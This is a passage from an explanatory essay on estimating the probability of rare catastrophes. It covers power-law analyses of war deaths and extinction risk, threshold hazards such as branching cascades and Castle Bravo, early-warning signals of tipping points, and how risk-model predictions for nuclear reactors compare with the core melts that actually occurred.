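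That test favours the view that nothing changed, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. If every year were alike, five or fewer of the 24 large wars would fall in the last 64 of the 181 years about 10% of the time. Even if we choose the two rates that fit best in hindsight, the likelihood ratio in favour of a change in 1940 is only about 3.3. Someone who initially thought a lasting change as likely as not should end up at most 77% confident in it.

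Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes his remark that the long peace "has simply balanced the books" after the violence of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. In Clauset's model each war is independent of the last, so a violent period does not make a quiet one more likely, though the phrase may suggest that it does.

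Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer list. It covers 565 conflicts since Boudicca's revolt in AD 60 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and killings by the bloodiest dictatorships. They estimated ξ at about 1.5 to 1.6, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.63 to 0.67. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, so they considered sixty years without one far too short to show a decline. At that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%.

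But the average of 93 years covers two millennia, and for most of that time the world had so few people that a toll of 5 million was hard to reach. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each toll to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years, which reduces the chance of sixty quiet years to about 18%. Counting ancient conflicts that nobody recorded would reduce that chance further. The calm could still be luck, though less plausibly than the 93-year average suggests.

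Pinker replied to Taleb that the book never claimed that another great war was impossible. It discusses the fat tail of war sizes at length, and describes a war with 100 million deaths as extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". Both sides therefore agree that the danger remains but disagree about whether it has shrunk, and counts of wars cannot yet show which side is right. Clauset accepts that other research links democracy, alliances and trade to a lower risk of war, and concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

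The evidence for a decline in war also depends on the unit. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, repeated Clauset's comparison using battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world and found more evidence of a decline. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. But he acknowledged in an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile* that a person's chance of dying in a war can fall while the chance of a war that kills 20 million stays the same.

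Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, found signs of a change without adjusting for population. He searched Clauset's 51 largest wars for the date at which their sizes changed most, which was February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The tail index is 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones. If Hjort had picked that date in advance, so large a difference would have had a 0.7% chance of arising by luck. But he found the date by searching, which makes a large difference more likely to arise by luck. His general test for a change at any date did not reject a constant process, and a version tuned to detect such a change gave a 6% chance of so strong a signal by luck.

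Clauset's list ends in 2003. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that researchers at Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since their records began in 1946. About 244,600 people died in all conflicts that year, the most since 1994. The Uppsala count includes conflicts much too small for Clauset's list, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they do not support the idea that the peace is becoming more secure.

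### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

To estimate the chance that a war kills everyone, we can multiply the share of wars that reach the threshold by the chance that such a war grows to 8 billion deaths:

(51/95) × (7,061/8,000,000,000)^0.53 ≈ 0.00033

The estimated chance that any one war kills everyone is about 3 in 10,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller got the same figure from his own fit in *Only the Dead* (2019). At one war every 1.91 years, about 39 wars would begin by 2100, and the chance that at least one of them kills everyone would be about 1.3%. Stephen Clare, who has studied the risk of war between great powers, got 0.95% for 2023 to 2099 by a similar method.

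The calculation extends the curve to a toll about 480 times that of the Second World War, so small errors in its slope have large effects. Eight billion is about 1.1 million times 7,061, so changing the tail index by one standard error, 0.07, changes the result by a factor of 1.1 million^0.07, or about 2.7. An index of 0.60 gives a 0.5% chance by 2100, and an index of 0.46 gives 3.4%. Averaging over the whole range of uncertainty raises the chance from 1.3% to about 2%, for the same reason that Clauset's 43% is higher than 37%.

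If the change that Hjort found is real, the later index of 0.93 applies, and the estimated chance of an extinction war by 2100 falls much further, to about 1 in 15,000. But that index comes from only 14 wars and has a standard error of about 0.25, so shifting it by one standard error now changes the estimate by a factor of more than 30.

The formula also equates extinction with 8 billion battle deaths, but wars usually kill civilians too. If one civilian died for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, which raises the estimate by about 44%. On the other hand, a war that had killed nine people in ten would probably stop, because few people would be left to fight or supply the armies. A curve fitted to wars that killed less than 1% of humanity in battle can't show whether this would happen.

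Cirillo and Taleb limited their curve with the conversion they later applied to epidemics, which keeps every toll below the world's population. Under their published values, a conflict that has passed 145,000 deaths has about a 1 in 900 chance of killing 90% of humanity and no chance of killing everyone. The difference comes from the algebra of the conversion. No conflict on their list killed more than 19% of the people then alive. That figure is for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period; it covers decades of fighting and depends on very uncertain population estimates.

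Clauset made a less extreme calculation, for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median wait is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of a wait under 400 years and a 5% chance of one over about 11,000. He told Nautilus that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He argued that if the same process had operated throughout human history, it would probably have produced a war of that size already, so the process must have changed at some point. His argument is weaker than it seems, because the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800. But it shows that a curve can fit two centuries of data well and still fail outside that period.

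The same method gives a far lower figure for terrorism. A power law fitted to about 13,000 attacks over fifty years has a tail index of 1.4. Extended to human extinction, it implies a chance of about 3 in a billion over the next fifty years. That requires extending the curve from the September 11 attacks to 8 billion deaths, a factor of nearly 3 million. The index also drifted between about 0.75 and 1.75 during the period. When the curve is extended that far, the lowest and highest values give probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly 3 million.

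### Why another analysis gives one in a hundred billion

Vasco Grilo (2024) concluded in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* that the risk of human extinction from war is astronomically low. He used Peter Brecke's catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000, which includes civilian deaths and deaths from famine and disease. For each of the 601 years, he divided deaths by the world's population. Because early records miss most deaths, he scaled the numbers up using Brecke's guesses about the share recorded, such as 3% to 5% in 1400 and 90% in 1900.

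Grilo then fitted power laws to the worst years and varied how many years he included. Using the worst 48% of years, he got a yearly extinction risk similar to Clare's. When he used only years in which conflicts killed more than about 0.1% of humanity, the estimate was about 1 in 100,000. For the 32 worst years, it was about 1 in 110 billion (9 × 10^(−12)). The estimates fall because the curve becomes much steeper above 0.1%, and the adjusted deaths did not reach 1% of humanity in any year.

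He gives most weight to the steepest part, since extinction lies at the far end of the tail. Extreme value theory rests on the same idea, which is a fair objection to Clauset's curve. Of the 51 wars that determine the curve's slope, 27 killed fewer than 26,625 soldiers, and it is not obvious why those wars should help us estimate the chance of one that kills billions.

Grilo's 32 worst years contain much less information than 32 separate wars would. Most of the killing in a war happens over several consecutive years, so many of them may come from the same conflict. The very worst fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, which included the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). They rank first only because he multiplied the recorded deaths from that time by about 12, and without the adjustment the worst years are those of the two world wars. Brecke described his estimates of the missing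 deaths as "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

In the 30 worst years, war killed between about 0.6% and just under 1% of humanity, a range of less than a factor of two. Grilo measured a tail index of roughly 4 over this short range and extrapolated it to death rates about 100 times higher. Over a factor of 100, an index of 4 reduces the chance by a factor of 100 million, while Clauset's index of 0.53 reduces it by a factor of about 11. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two results. Counting by year widens the gap, because a war that killed everyone over five years might not kill 100% of the world's original population in any single year.

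The table compares the estimates, with the yearly chances carried forward to 2100.

| Data and curve | Chance of extinction per year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset's wars, tail index 0.53 | 1 in 5,800 | 1.3% |
| The same, index 0.46 | 1 in 2,200 | 3.4% |
| The same, index 0.60 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.5% |
| Hjort's index for wars since 1965 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.006% |
| Grilo's 60 worst years, generalized Pareto | 1 in 2,900 | 2.6% |
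| Grilo's years above about 0.1%, power law | 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% |
| Grilo's 32 worst years, power law | 1 in 110 billion | 0.00000007% |

Estimates from Grilo's data thus differ by a factor of about 40 million, depending on the curve and the starting point. He rejects the generalized Pareto result because the curve looks like a bad fit on a graph, although it scored slightly better than the power law on a standard measure of fit. He also tried 111 types of distribution, which gave a median estimate of zero and a 95th percentile of 5% a year. The 5% figure cannot be right, since at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

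Grilo's figure of 1 in 110 billion a year would be credible only if we were almost certain that the steep curve continues. If we are 99.9% sure that it does and give the remaining 0.1% to Clauset's curve, the combined risk is about 1 in 6 million a year. That is nearly 20,000 times Grilo's figure, and almost all of the risk comes from Clauset's curve. Treating 1.3% as a measurement would be just as careless, because the data fit a wide range of curves. We have to choose among them based on how wars grow and what might stop them.

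### What could limit the size of a war

Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that governments can manage only so many allies, fronts and supplies at once. Both limits are plausible, but the world wars went on for years despite them. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky's statistical evidence came from the 13 largest wars on their list, which is too few to show where the distribution departs from a power law.

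Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how wars become large. A war can start with intense fighting, last a long time, or escalate. They divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. In 44% of cases the number of deaths stayed the same, partly because the data sometimes spread a war's total evenly over its years. Otherwise it was about as likely to rise as to fall. With each further year of fighting, a war's yearly deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and about a 1% chance of increasing at least tenfold.

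Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less intense the next year, but large wars between states showed no such tendency. Clauset, Walter and colleagues suggest an explanation: a civil war can draw on only one country's population and rebels have limited means, whereas states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. In the First World War, alliances spread the fighting across much of Europe.

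They then simulated wars by drawing a duration and a first-year death toll at random and multiplying the toll by a random factor each year. This closely reproduced the sizes of real civil wars. Simulated wars between states never became large enough without the yearly changes, but came close to Richardson's law when these were included. The simulation resembles Reed and Hughes's model, in which growth that stops at a random moment produces a power law.

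There is less evidence on wars between states, the kind that matters most here. The data contain only 97 yearly changes from 18 such wars, so Clauset, Walter and colleagues used the changes seen in civil wars for their simulations and multiplied the first-year death tolls by 20. The best-fitting version applied two changes a year instead of one, though other versions also fitted. The simulations show that escalation can produce Richardson's law, but they don't show that wars between states can keep escalating at any size, because no war after 1946 came close to the size of the Second World War.

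If wars between states keep the same chance of escalating as they grow, there is no reason for the curve to bend just above the largest war so far. But the explanation for why civil wars shrink would eventually apply to a world war too. Once every large country is fighting, no new allies are left to join, and the war has to draw on a population that can only shrink. A war fought by armies would therefore probably run out of soldiers and supplies well before it killed everyone.

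Modern weapons could remove the limits that distance and army size placed on deaths in earlier wars. Paraguay may have lost more than half its population in the war of 1864 to 1870, but nobody at the time had the means to kill people on every continent. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, a war in ancient Italy could not have affected anyone in Australia. Nuclear weapons can kill enormous numbers of people without a larger army, and a pathogen released in a war could keep spreading after the governments that started the war had collapsed.

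Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, yet the tail remained steep. But only the last 55 years of those data include nuclear weapons, and only two of these weapons were used in war. Grilo separately estimated the extinction risk from nuclear war, based on its likely effects, at about 5.5 × 10^(−10) a year. That is about 9,000 times lower than the figure he attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord, so thinking about the mechanism has not removed the disagreement either. The disagreement is now at least about questions that people can investigate, such as how many would starve after a nuclear war.

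Nuclear weapons may also make large wars rarer and worse. Suppose fear of escalation prevents nine out of ten large wars, but the tenth kills a hundred times as many people as it otherwise would. Expected deaths would rise tenfold. If large wars had previously come every six years, they would now come about every sixty, and for most of their lives many people would see only the drop in the number of wars.

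## Hazards that appear only past a threshold

The extreme events in a fat tail come from the same process as the ordinary ones, so a long enough record will eventually include some. A threshold hazard becomes serious only when some variable passes a certain level, so a record from below that level, however long, contains no events from the dangerous process.

### Cascades above and below the threshold

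Branching models describe things that spread by triggering more of themselves. Suppose each event, such as an infection or a failed power line, triggers R others on average. One initial event leads to R more in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on, so the average size of the whole cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This holds only if R is below 1. When R is above 1, each round is on average larger than the one before, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of things to spread to. The last column of the table assumes that the number of further events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent chance events.

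| R | Average cascade | Chance of at least 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 19% |

The largest of a million cascades at R = 0.5 will probably contain about 50 events, and the largest of a billion only about 80. For disaster sizes with a tail index of 1.1, by contrast, the largest disaster in a record with a thousand times as much data would typically be about 500 times as large. If a million cascades all stay below 100 events, the rule of three excludes a rate of larger ones above 3 in a million. That limit is correct at R = 0.5 but does not apply at R = 1.1, where 19% of cascades are that large.

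The observer can still infer from the record's average size of 2 that R is 0.5, so R would have to double to reach the threshold. Whether it could double depends on things that aren't in the record, such as how many people are immune to an infection and how often people meet.

After R passes 1, nothing may seem to have changed for a while. At R = 1.1, 82% of cascades still die out, so there is a 38% chance that the first five after the crossing all do. The cascades that die out contain about 11 events on average, much like cascades at R = 0.9. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* notes that random noise hides the early spread of a disease when cases are few, and that many infected people do not know they are infected or do not report it.

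Physicists have used the same model to approach a threshold safely. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so R rose as the pile grew. The team added dozens of layers without starting a self-sustaining reaction, and someone who only counted layers might have expected that the next one would not start one either.

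Fermi's team measured the neutrons instead. If R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the average chain grows from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and it is hard to see what comes next. The reciprocals are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which would reach zero at the next step. By graphing the reciprocals, Fermi could predict roughly which layer would make the pile critical before anyone added it. He could do this with data only from below the threshold because he knew the mechanism and was measuring the quantity that mattered.

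### Castle Bravo and the overlooked reaction

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15. The usual explanation is that its designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common of the two natural forms of lithium.

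That reaction does have a threshold. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) explains that neutrons below about 3 million electronvolts produce tritium, a fusion fuel, only from lithium-6. At 14 million electronvolts, lithium-7 yields about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. No number of experiments with slow neutrons would have revealed this. Los Alamos scientists first reported seeing part of the reaction in a paper published on the day of the test, and by July their estimate of its strength had risen more than sixfold.

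The lithium-7 explanation of Bravo's yield is wrong, though it would have been a perfect example of a hidden threshold. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, describe calculations with modern computer codes in which lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

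The yield was also less surprising than the legend suggests. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the designers had calculated a maximum possible yield of 15 megatons and sent that figure to the test's scientific leaders eleven days beforehand. Fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, but it would have reached their atolls even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield.

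Planners made a worse mistake about the fallout. In 1952 the United States tested Mike, a 10.4-megaton device. Nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave, so the planners moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. They then measured surprisingly little contamination. Partly for this reason and partly to save money, they decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls for the 1954 tests. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, however, one harmless trial excludes only a chance of harm above 95%. Bravo is therefore a better example of trusting a very short record than of crossing a threshold.

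### Early-warning signals

In 2009, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, suggested that many systems change in recognisable ways as they approach a threshold, even when nobody understands their details. One of their examples is a model of a harvested population, such as a fish stock, whose density X changes at the rate

dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

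The first term is natural growth and the second is the catch, whose maximum rate is c. A healthy stock settles where growth balances the catch, at about 8.9 when c is 1, 7.3 when c is 2, and 5.0 when c is 2.6. At 2.61 the stock collapses to about 0.4. Lowering c back to 2.6 does not restore the stock, which recovers only if c falls below about 1.8. Until the collapse, a fisheries manager would have seen only a gradual decline.

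The warning is that the stock recovers more slowly from small disturbances, such as a bad winter, when it is near the threshold. This is called critical slowing down. Suppose the stock keeps a fraction k of its deviation from its usual level from one season to the next, and each season adds a random shock with variance σ². The variance of its fluctuations is then σ²/(1 − k²), which grows from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50 times σ² as k rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. An observer can look for growing fluctuations and a stronger correlation between successive measurements. In a simulation by Scheffer and colleagues, the correlation was 0.76 far from the threshold and 0.90 close to it.

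They also cite some successes with real data. The correlation rose before all eight of the abrupt ancient climate changes that one analysis examined, and the variance of electrical activity in the brain can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a whole-lake experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. They found warning signals more than a year before the transition was complete, although the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared.

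Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers that applied early warning signals to real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. They advise caution about this success rate because most of the researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred and looked for signals in hindsight, and because journals tend to publish positive results. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* reports that some studies did not make sure the signal came from data recorded before the transition. The transition itself increases both variance and correlation, so including it can create a signal that was not present beforehand.

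Studies of only collapsed systems cannot show how often the signal appears in systems that don't collapse. If the signal preceded 70% of collapses but also appeared in 35% of comparable stable periods, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and seeing it would only double the odds of a collapse.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared temperature records from five honey bee hives that mites eventually destroyed with records from five treated hives that survived. They scored each signal on how well it separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. With so few hives, chance could easily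 explain all of these differences from 0.5.

Their simulations give a more general reason for doubt. The modeled colony does have a threshold, but a year of data from it gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled it. In a much longer simulated record, the signal took about 1,600 days, or more than four years, to become detectable. Mites can destroy a real colony within one or two years.

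A signal can also fail because the system never approaches the threshold gradually. Scheffer and colleagues note that a rare shock can push a system over the threshold from a safe distance, and that outside conditions can change too quickly for any slowing to show. False alarms can arise when the disturbances change. For example, the Amazon has had three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005, and Dakos and colleagues note that these alter the signals observed in the forest.

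These problems matter most for systems that people cannot watch tip repeatedly. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* treats sleep onset as a tipping point, and because people fall asleep every night, a method based on it could be checked against many transitions. Some climate models suggest that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, could collapse. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) notes that nobody has observed such a collapse, so researchers have to test warning methods on simulated ones.

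Lohmann (2025) simulated a circulation that can shut down in two regions, one after the other, in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*. The trend in the early-warning signals depended on which quantity he measured, so it was hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse would follow, or when. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold. According to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), methods tuned to detect past tipping points accurately may miss future ones or raise false alarms.

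### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes, introduced the term "dragon king" in 2009 for an extreme event that is too large to fit the distribution of other events because a different mechanism produced it. "King" refers to a monarch whose fortune is far above the power law that describes his subjects' wealth, and "dragon" to an animal unlike any other. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities.

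The branching model can produce dragon kings. If an infection with R = 1.1 enters a population of a million people with no immunity, it usually dies out after infecting about 11 people. In the other 18% of cases it takes off and infects about 176,000. Hardly any outbreaks fall in between, so a curve fitted to the small ones would assign practically no probability to an outbreak of 176,000.

However, a very large event is only weak evidence of a separate mechanism. Under a power law with tail index a, the largest event is more than ten times as large as the second largest with probability 10^(−a). This probability is 8% for an index of 1.1 and 30% for the index of 0.53 that Clauset found for wars. Calling such an event a dragon king therefore requires some evidence about what caused it.

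Sornette argues that dragon kings are partly predictable, unlike Taleb's black swans, because the mechanisms behind them leave traces as they build up. In a stock-market bubble, for instance, investors who imitate one another can drive prices up faster than exponentially, which cannot last. He and others later looked for dragon kings among nuclear accidents. The argument is reasonable where a system approaches its threshold gradually and people can measure the approach. It is difficult to apply to markets. Scheffer and colleagues point out that traders remove any predictable pattern by profiting from it, and that unusual calm sometimes comes before an abrupt change.

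### Evidence that a threshold is near

Almost any quantity might have a dangerous threshold somewhere, so that possibility is no reason to think that one is close. If we assume that a threshold exists but have no idea where, a formula like the one Littlewood and Strigini used for running time gives an even chance of crossing it whenever the quantity reaches twice its previous maximum. The Mike test of 1952 was about 46 times as powerful as the largest earlier American test, so the formula would have given a 98% chance of crossing the threshold, whatever the imagined disaster.

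Scientists did worry that Mike might set off an underwater landslide and a tsunami, or throw up enough dust to cool the Earth. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a meeting in Chicago that September at which oceanographers and engineers considered the tsunami. They knew that the force of the explosion was the variable that mattered, and they had a mechanism in the collapse of the atoll's edge. They also had measurements of natural underwater slides at Bikini and other atolls. They concluded that the risk was too small to justify major changes to the test but recommended precautions. An Air Force study found no appreciable chance of a change in climate. Neither disaster happened. One success cannot show that the estimates were right, but others could at least check the reasons behind them.

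Any claim that a threshold is near would be worth taking seriously if it came with the same three things, a named variable, a mechanism and a measurement. This includes claims based on formal models in which the risk from AI suddenly jumps. Without a measurement, we can't tell how far away the threshold is, even if we understand the mechanism well. A fishery manager who knows the equation for the stock but not the current value of c can't tell whether a collapse is decades away or will follow the next small increase in fishing.

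## Nuclear accidents compared with the predictions of risk models

Engineers know a good deal about how a reactor core melts. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core overheats if its cooling fails for long enough. In the early 1970s there had been too few core melts to estimate their rate by counting, so American officials turned to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate it. Power reactors have since run for more than 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), which is enough for a rough check of the calculation.

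### How a PRA works

An analyst first lists the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each event, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, until every path ends in a safe shutdown or a melted core. To find how often a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The probabilities of these causes come mostly from the service records of pumps, valves and switches.

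Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, and its core melts only if two cooling systems then both fail. For every 10,000 times each system is needed, its pump fails to start 5 times, a valve sticks 3 times, and the maintenance crew has left another valve closed 2 times. Any of these faults disables the system, so it fails about 1 time in 1,000. If the two systems fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million, and the core melts once in 10 million years.

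Now suppose the same crew services both systems, and half the times it leaves one valve closed, it also leaves the other closed. Both systems then fail together about 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often as before. The figures for the individual parts are all still correct, and better pumps would hardly reduce the risk.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an early example of ignoring common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year. It assumed that three main subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years, independently of one another. The paper applies the same reasoning to the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year,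 independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve that year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled twelve at once. A good probabilistic risk assessment includes the probabilities of shared causes, but only those the analyst has thought of.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1960s a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10^16 a year. Bartel (2016) points out in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that, at 1 in 10^16, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission understood that common-cause failures had largely caused the error, and did not publish the work.

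In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, using fault trees. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study?" More than 50 people worked on the study for three years. The final report, published in October 1975, estimated the rate of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) also gives the study's upper bound of about 1 in 3,300.

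Rasmussen's team thought it significant that similar reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year at 95% confidence, so it gave almost no support to the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000.

Members of Congress complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, appointed a panel under the physicist Hal Lewis to review it. In September 1978 the panel praised the report's method and recommended using it in regulation, but found that the team had understated its uncertainty and handled earthquakes, fires and human error badly. The team had also studied only two reactors, and only accidents at full power. Lewis told the NRC that the uncertainties made the report useless for judging reactors.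 In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

### Three core melts

Benjamin and colleagues compared early and later risk estimates for reactors, as they did for the shuttle. They counted three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, an early rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's estimate.

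The upper figure is probably too high, because a count that stops just after an accident exaggerates the rate. The usual correction leaves out the final accident, which gives 1 in 4,000, or five times the prediction. The lower figure is based on only three accidents, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, and just includes the predicted 1 in 20,000. The observed rate was also below the study's upper bound. So by this count, the study's best estimate was probably too low, but its stated range was wide enough.

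We can learn more from how the accidents happened. At Three Mile Island, pumps in the secondary cooling circuit failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated it was closed, so the operators didn't realise the reactor was losing coolant. The study had estimated the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core, but it did not include the possibility that poor instruments might mislead the operators. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions that nobody had expected. Analysts call these errors of commission, and risk studies at the time did not cover them.

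Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known type of accident. On that view, known routes produced one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted 1 in 20,000, and routes missing from the study produced the other two. But one accident is very little evidence that the study estimated the risk from known routes correctly. Even Fukushima's classification is doubtful, since Escobar Rangel and Lévêque say that evidence of earlier waves more than 10 metres high in the area appeared in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that the plant's operator ignored it.

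### How the count changes the answer

There is no complete official list of core melts, so each researcher decides what to include. Raju counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted: the three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count ten accidents, treating Fukushima as one and adding four from 1959 to 1967, mostly at experimental reactors.

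The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, put the world's total operating experience at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026. The table uses that total for every row except the American one, which uses the 4,880 reactor-years given in Idaho National Laboratory's *DEGB Technical Assessment* (2026).

| Accidents counted | Core melts | Reactor-years per core melt | Multiple of the 1975 prediction |
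|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial reactors only | 1 | 4,880 | 4.1 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 6,850 | 2.9 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 3,430 | 5.8 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 2,570 | 7.8 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 2,060 | 9.7 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 12 | 1,710 | 12 |

Raju argues for counting Fukushima as three because each reactor contributes its own operating years to the total. This is right for estimating the expected number of melted cores. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often accidents happen. A statistical test that treats them as independent makes the same mistake General Electric made in 1966.

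The accidents of 1959 and 1961 happened at the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California and a small military reactor in Idaho. Neither reactor is on the IAEA's list of power reactors, so counting these accidents raises the accident total without adding the years those reactors ran. The accidents also provide little evidence about the large water-cooled plants that Rasmussen's team studied.

Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike either of the two American reactors in the study, so counting it against the prediction is not entirely fair. The American record alone fits the prediction reasonably well, since the predicted rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years gives about a 22% chance of at least one melt in 4,880 reactor-years. But a rate ten times as high would give a 30% chance of one melt or none, so the American record isn't enough to tell which rate is right.

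The rates in the table are lower than the ones published after Fukushima only because reactors have since run for about 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. Even if the true rate were still 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, there would be about a 30% chance of no meltdowns in that time.

### Whether reactors have become safer

A simple count of accidents treats a reactor from 1960 and one from 2010 as equally dangerous. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used the same ten accidents to fit four models with different assumptions about how the risk changes over time.

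| Assumption | Yearly risk per reactor before Fukushima | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same, starting from a PRA estimate | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| The rate falls steadily | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count for more than early ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 500 |

They prefer the last model, because a new accident reveals weaknesses that other reactors probably share. In their results, this model's estimate of the risk rises about 44-fold after Fukushima, although they give tenfold in the abstract. The final figure of 1 in 500 is hard to believe, as it implies almost one core melt a year among the world's 433 reactors at the time. The assumption of steady improvement gives a pre-Fukushima rate below the PRA estimates of the time. With so few accidents, the answer depends mostly on each model's assumptions about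 learning.

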